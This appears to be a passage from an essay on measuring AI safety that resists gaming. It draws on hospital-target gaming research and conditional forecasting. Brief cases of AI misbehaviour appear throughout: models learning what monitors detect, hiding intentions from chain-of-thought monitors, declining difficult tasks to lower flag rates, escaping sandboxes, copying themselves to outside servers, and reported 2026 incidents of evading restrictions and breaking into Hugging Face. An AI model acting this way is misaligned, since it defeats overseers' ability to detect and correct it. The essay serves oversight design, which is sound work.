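English hospitals could bring in extra staff for the measured period because they knew when it was. Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some of the assessment unpredictable, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. An AI company's auditors could choose at random which weeks, teams and incident files to examine. Random selection works against adversarial gaming, which relies on knowing what the overseer will look at. If the auditors also read complete sessions, they may find unintentional problems such as the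 shortened logs.

Audits take skilled labour, and a small audit is more likely to detect repeated misclassification than isolated cases. Suppose a company recorded 400 incidents and wrongly downgraded 20 of them. An auditor who examines 30 incidents at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the company downgraded only four, the chance falls to about 27%, and those four may be the worst incidents of the year. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily among incidents near the threshold for "serious".

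Statistical detectors are also easier to evade when their thresholds are predictable. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended a method of monitoring deaths that, when applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have evaded detection if he had known the thresholds, since he appeared able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. The test on old records is limited because Shipman didn't know that anyone would analyse them this way. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident has a similar limitation, because later models may have learned what its monitors detect.

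### Fixed definitions

A developer can prevent most of the changes in the invented chart by writing down in advance what counts as a serious incident, a session and a monitored project, and how long a review may take. For example, a case still open after 60 days could count as serious until somebody shows otherwise. Setting these rules in advance addresses the causal mechanism and the simplest kinds of adversarial gaming.

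Definitions become outdated as agents take on new work, so the company will sometimes have to change them. As with a change of monitor, it can report figures under both the old and new definitions for a while, though this takes some extra classification work. Fixed thresholds can also be gamed, because everyone knows exactly where they are. When ambulances had an eight-minute limit, some services recorded times just inside it. Inspectors noticed because they looked at the whole distribution of times, not only the share that met the target. An AI company that scores incidents from 1 to 10 and calls anything from 7 upwards serious should publish the number of incidents at every score. If the number of 7s falls while the number of 6s rises, the board should ask to see some of the incidents scored 6.

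Targets that depend on past results can discourage large improvements. If the board sets next year's limit just below this year's flag rate, managers who expect to stay have a reason not to lower the rate too much at once. Soviet factory directors likewise tried to exceed the plan by only a little, because a large success would raise the next year's target.

### Outside verification

The rated organisations supplied much of the data behind their star ratings, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The patient survey was useful because hospitals couldn't edit the answers. An AI developer could commission an outside survey that asks a random sample of customers whether an agent did anything they hadn't authorised, then compare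 the answers with its own count of unauthorised actions. Customers won't notice everything, but their mistakes will differ from the monitor's.

Outside reviewers need access to confidential records, and they may depend on the company to explain those records. They also need a reason to investigate thoroughly. In the Soviet Union, supervisors depended on the same indicators as the factories they supervised, and many tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Directors of an AI company whose bonuses depend on its incident rate would have the same conflict of interest. An auditor who chooses the sample, reports to somebody outside the company and can't lose the contract over a bad result would be more credible.

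Inspection visits can reveal problems that the data don't show. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit. At an AI company, an inspector might learn more from talking informally with an engineer than from looking at more metrics, but engineers can't report misbehaviour that the model has also hidden from them.

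### Keeping a measure out of rewards

People have no reason to manipulate a metric if they gain nothing from it. A company can apply this to its staff as well as its models by leaving the flag rate out of bonus and promotion decisions, but doing so also weakens the incentive to improve. Wales had broadly similar funding and goals to England but didn't tie ratings to sanctions, and LSE's *Impact case study* reports that by 2002 hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. The same research found that strong incentives improve reported performance but also lead to attempts at gaming.

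As a compromise, a developer could train against one monitor and report results from a second that never affects training. If training cuts the first monitor's recall from 80% to 10% while the second's stays at 80%, the second will show that the misbehaviour continues. But two monitors that read the same chain of thought could both fail when the model stops writing down its intentions, so the second should use different evidence, such as network records or the files the agent changed. The developer also has to avoid using the second monitor in repeated release decisions, or they will gradually select models that it doesn't flag either.

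Withholding a measure from rewards does nothing about ordinary luck in the scores. For that, the developer has to test the winner again.

### Indicators in pairs

Some pairs of metrics are hard to improve together except by improving safety. A developer could report its flag rate alongside the share of staged misbehaviour that the monitor catches. If engineers make the monitor less sensitive, it raises fewer flags but also catches a smaller share of the staged cases. The developer could also report how long staff take to close alerts alongside the share of closed alerts that an auditor reopens. Staff who close alerts without reading them would improve the first measure but worsen the second.

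Pairs of metrics also reduce the effect of lucky errors. If two metrics each correlate 0.6 with true safety and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.73. Of 100 versions, the one with the highest average is about 1.8 standard deviations safer than the mean, compared with 1.5 for the one that scores highest on a single metric.

An agent or a manager may still find a way to satisfy both measures. If an agent declines every difficult task, its flag rate falls while the monitor's performance on staged cases stays the same, so the developer also needs to track how much work the agent completes. Adding more measures helps only up to a point. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which incentives distort behaviour whether they rest on a few good measures or many poor ones, if the measures omit something important. The star ratings used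 about 50 kinds of targets, but a 2004 study found that they had no relation to the quality of adult critical care.

The British Health and Safety Executive's guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) recommends pairing a leading and a lagging indicator for every important control. The leading indicator shows whether the control is working as intended, and the lagging indicator shows when it has failed to achieve its purpose. For a sandbox, the leading indicator might be the share of connections that withstood a staged escape attempt this month, and the lagging indicator might be the number of times an agent actually escaped.

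| Connections that withstood staged escapes | Actual escapes | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | None | The sandbox works, or both indicators miss the same weakness |
| Nearly all | Several | The staged tests leave out a route that agents use |
| Few | None | The company has been lucky, or nobody detects the escapes |
| Few | Several | The sandbox doesn't work |

The pair is most useful in the two middle rows, because either indicator alone could have reassured somebody. Each control needs its own pair, and somebody has to investigate whenever the two indicators disagree. The method is weakest against gaming in the first row. A team under pressure can choose to test only the connections it knows are sound, and if agents leave by an unlisted connection, both indicators will look excellent. A developer can make this less likely by having people outside the team list the connections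 and choose which ones to test each month.

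## Linking early indicators to long-run outcomes with conditional forecasts

A board with reliable metrics must still judge how much a bad reading this year should raise its estimate of a serious failure in five years. With enough past experiments, the company's staff could estimate the link statistically, for instance with a surrogate index. If they have no past cases, they can ask forecasters for two conditional probabilities: the chance of the failure if an early indicator occurs, and the chance if it doesn't.

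### Updating on an indicator

Suppose a company's forecasters see a 10% chance that its agents will badly damage another organisation within five years. As an indicator, they choose an agent getting out of its sandbox within a year and staying out for at least an hour. They think this has a 60% chance of happening if the serious failure is coming, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Among 1,000 companies in this position, we would expect these numbers:

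| | Escape in the first year | No escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure within five years | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No serious failure | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 companies with an escape, 60 later have a serious failure, so observing an escape raises the probability of a serious failure from 10% to about 18%. Of the 670 without one, 40 do, so observing a year without an escape lowers the probability to about 6%.

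The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the failure is coming, divided by its probability if the failure isn't. For an escape it is 0.6/0.3, or 2. Forecasters can use it to update the odds directly:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of failure start at 1 to 9, and an escape doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or 18%. A year without an escape has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Even an alarming event should not change the estimate if it is equally likely whether or not failure occurs, because its likelihood ratio is 1.

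The two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 10% (0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0%). Forecasters who expect the year's news to leave them more worried on average should raise their estimate now. Some combinations of answers break this rule. If a forecaster gives the indicator a 50% chance, and the failure a 30% chance if the indicator occurs, the overall chance of failure is at least 15%, so it can't be 10%.

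A year with no reported escape lowers the probability to 6% only if the company would notice any escape. If its monitor catches 60% of escapes and raises no false alarms, a year without an alarm lowers the probability to 8%.

### The value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ranks indicators by their value of information. This measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the indicator occurs. The institute expresses it as a share of what the forecaster would learn from an oracle who revealed the long-run outcome itself. The calculation starts from a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p:

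H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is zero when the answer is certain and highest when p is 50%. The value of information is H at the original probability minus the average H after the update. Dividing this value by the original H gives the share.

The table compares the sandbox escape with a more dramatic indicator, in which an agent copies itself to an outside server and evades removal for a week. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening within a year if the serious failure is coming, and a 0.1% chance otherwise.

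| | Escape for an hour | Copy survives for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of seeing it | 33% | 0.29% |
| Probability of failure if it occurs | 18% | 69% |
| Probability of failure if it doesn't | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncertainty removed, on average | 5.3% | 0.9% |

A surviving copy would be terrible news, but the company will almost certainly not see one, and not seeing one would hardly change its estimate. Whether an escape occurs is about six times as informative, because either outcome would change the estimate noticeably.

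The institute's measure tracks changes in belief, but a board also has to consider whether the new belief would change what it does. Suppose the failure would cost $100 million and a precaution would halve its probability. If that probability is 10%, the precaution is worth $5 million. If the precaution costs $7 million, the board should buy it only after an escape, which raises the probability to about 18% and the precaution's worth to about $9.1 million. Knowing about escapes is therefore worth about $690,000 (a 0.33 chance of an escape × a $2.1 million net gain), while knowing about surviving copies is worth about $80,000. The ranking reverses if the precaution costs $12 million. The board wouldn't buy it even at 18%, so knowing about escapes has no value for this decision, while knowing about surviving copies is still worth about $65,000.

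### Asking experts for the best indicators

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for early indicators of whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Interviewers spent about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate short-term forecasts). They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of this risk, and offered $1,000 if an interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

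The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. The questions that passed this screen went into a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts, who were much more worried about AI, each answered a random few. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

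| Indicator | By | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| An AI system autonomously buys over $1 million of goods or services a year | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
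| Developers try to disable a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts found it most informative to ask whether anyone had managed to align a very capable system. But these averages depend on very few people. The 3.55% in the first row comes mostly from one superforecaster, whose value for the question was 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Each expert figure is an average of four to six answers.

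Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms. The comparison favours the interviews a little, because the team screened most of the interview questions for value but chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. Still, it suggests that forecasting whatever attracts attention isn't enough to find the most informative indicators.

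Indicators also overlap, so their effects can't be multiplied. Taken separately, four of the top questions would have raised the superforecasters' estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplied together, these exceed 1,400, which would take an estimate of 0.25% far above 100%. When seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of the four events, the worst combination raised their estimate by a factor of 10.7. Two of them had also about quadrupled their starting estimates since the first survey, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, changes about as large as the updates themselves.

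### How little the early evidence would settle

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether indicators could bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. In spring 2023 they recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

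The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who became less worried credited events outside the project, such as policymakers' attention to AI after GPT‑4's release. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

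Participants made forecasts on 33 candidate indicators. The best one for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the worried group was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they wanted demonstrations and not just theory. The worried group would worry less if there were no such finding, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. But for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

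Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. Another reason is that the two groups disagreed about when harm would occur. Their median estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%, but the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100. Evidence from before 2030 can't reveal much about a disagreement over later centuries.

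People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria. For example, one indicator in *Conditional Trees* was developers trying to disable a costly system after behaviour such as hacking or infiltrating important systems. In 2026, OpenAI took one model offline after it got round its restrictions, and other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. A worried reader might count one of these incidents as meeting the indicator, while a sceptic might call it a failed test environment.

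### From short-run accuracy to long-run accuracy

Few people have made long-range forecasts precise enough to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024) describes an exception. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers, or to change their borders, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Researchers could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

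Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Good short-run forecasts on a topic are therefore some evidence that longer ones on the same topic are useful. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and hurried answers, and they deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, whereas AI capabilities have changed quickly.

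Long-run forecasts also require adding up risk over time, which people tend to do badly. If the risk of a serious failure is 10% in each five-year period, it is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. A forecaster who answers 10%, 12% and 15% for five, ten and 25 years either expects the risk to fall sharply after the first five years or has not accounted for the extra time.

Short-run results may not show which side of the AI debate to trust, because if both sides make the same forecasts for 2030, they will be equally right or wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in an earlier tournament, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament barely changed either side's views.

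By 2026 the institute had found that AI was progressing faster than its median expert's short-run forecasts. This is a good reason to expect indicators of new capabilities sooner than that expert did, but a weaker reason to change the estimated probability of disaster given those indicators, since benchmark results don't test that estimate.

### Objections and replies

A conditional probability expresses a correlation, which may not be causal. The experts in *Conditional Trees* would cut their risk estimate to about 0.6 times its current value if, by 2050, no developer had needed to disable a power-seeking system. A law against disabling AI systems could produce that result without making anyone safer. A correlation is enough for deciding how worried to be, as long as nobody manipulates the indicator, but not for choosing a precaution. Companies often adopt a precaution because they already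 see danger, so forecasters should suppose that a coin toss decides whether the company adopts it.

Groups of forecasters can also share blind spots. If eight people each make an independent error of about 8 percentage points, their average will typically be off by about 3, but if their errors all come from the same mistaken assumption in the same essay, the average will still be off by about 8. This is a concern for the institute's studies because the eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had all taken part in the eight-week debate, and the worried experts came largely through the studies' funder and the effective altruism community. In *Roots of Disagreement*, a highly informative indicator for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. A company can collect forecasts before any discussion, recruit people from outside AI and report each group separately, but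 these steps don't help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose forecasters put a weight of 0.1 on evidence that the failure will happen and 0.3 on evidence that it won't, and leave the other 0.6 uncommitted. The evidence then supports a probability of failure between 10% and 70%. This range shows how uncertain the forecasters are, which a single estimate of 10% would hide, but the board still has to choose a threshold for acting.

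The last objection is hard to answer fully. If the outcome is due in 2100, no forecaster will learn the result in time to improve. Only one of the two conditional forecasts can be tested, because the indicator either occurs or it doesn't. A partial solution is to break the forecast into shorter links. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of short-run questions as early signs of which future is emerging. The company could forecast an escape by the end of 2027, a minor break-in by the end of 2028 if there is an escape, and a serious failure by 2031 if there is a break-in. It could score the first two forecasts within about two years and drop forecasters who do badly, but the final link would still depend on judgement.

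### Writing the forecast down before the data arrive

A forecast is most useful to a board if nobody can reinterpret it afterwards. Once an agent has escaped, a manager under pressure to launch may decide that this kind of escape was always likely and shouldn't count. AI companies already make some if-then commitments, in which they state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability. Painter, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, speaking as METR's policy director, presents such policies as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI progress. A company could do the same for its monitoring metrics, with an entry like this:

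| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Long-run outcome | By the end of 2031, the company's agents cause over $10 million of damage to another organisation |
| Indicator and threshold | By the end of 2027, an outside investigator confirms that an agent spent at least one hour outside its sandbox |
| Starting probability | 10% |
| Chance of the indicator | 60% if the failure is coming, 30% if it isn't |
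| Expected update | 18% if the indicator occurs, 6% if it doesn't |
| Action if it occurs | Cut agents off from outside networks until independent testers fail to get out for a month |
| Action if it doesn't | Keep current limits and set a new indicator for 2028 |
| Decision-maker | A named director who has no bonus tied to the launch |

The wording of a forecast needs the most work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score. Sometimes the data needed to score a forecast are secret, or nobody collects them any more. The company should therefore name the investigator, secure access to the logs and write down a few borderline cases, such as an agent that reaches an outside server but never sends it a command.

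Forecasters should give their probabilities, with brief explanations, before they see anyone else's. If one thinks an escape is 60% likely before a failure and another thinks 90%, their explanations may show that they have different kinds of escape in mind. The director should then check that the planned action makes sense at 18%. If the board would not act below 40%, it needs a stronger indicator or a cheaper precaution.

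The company should also record the update for a quiet year, because people rarely notice when nothing happens. If the monitor was off for part of 2027, the drop to 6% is too large, and the director should recalculate it using the monitor's actual coverage and recall. If the company later changes the threshold, it should keep the old entry and date the new one, so an auditor can see whether the change came before or after the escape.
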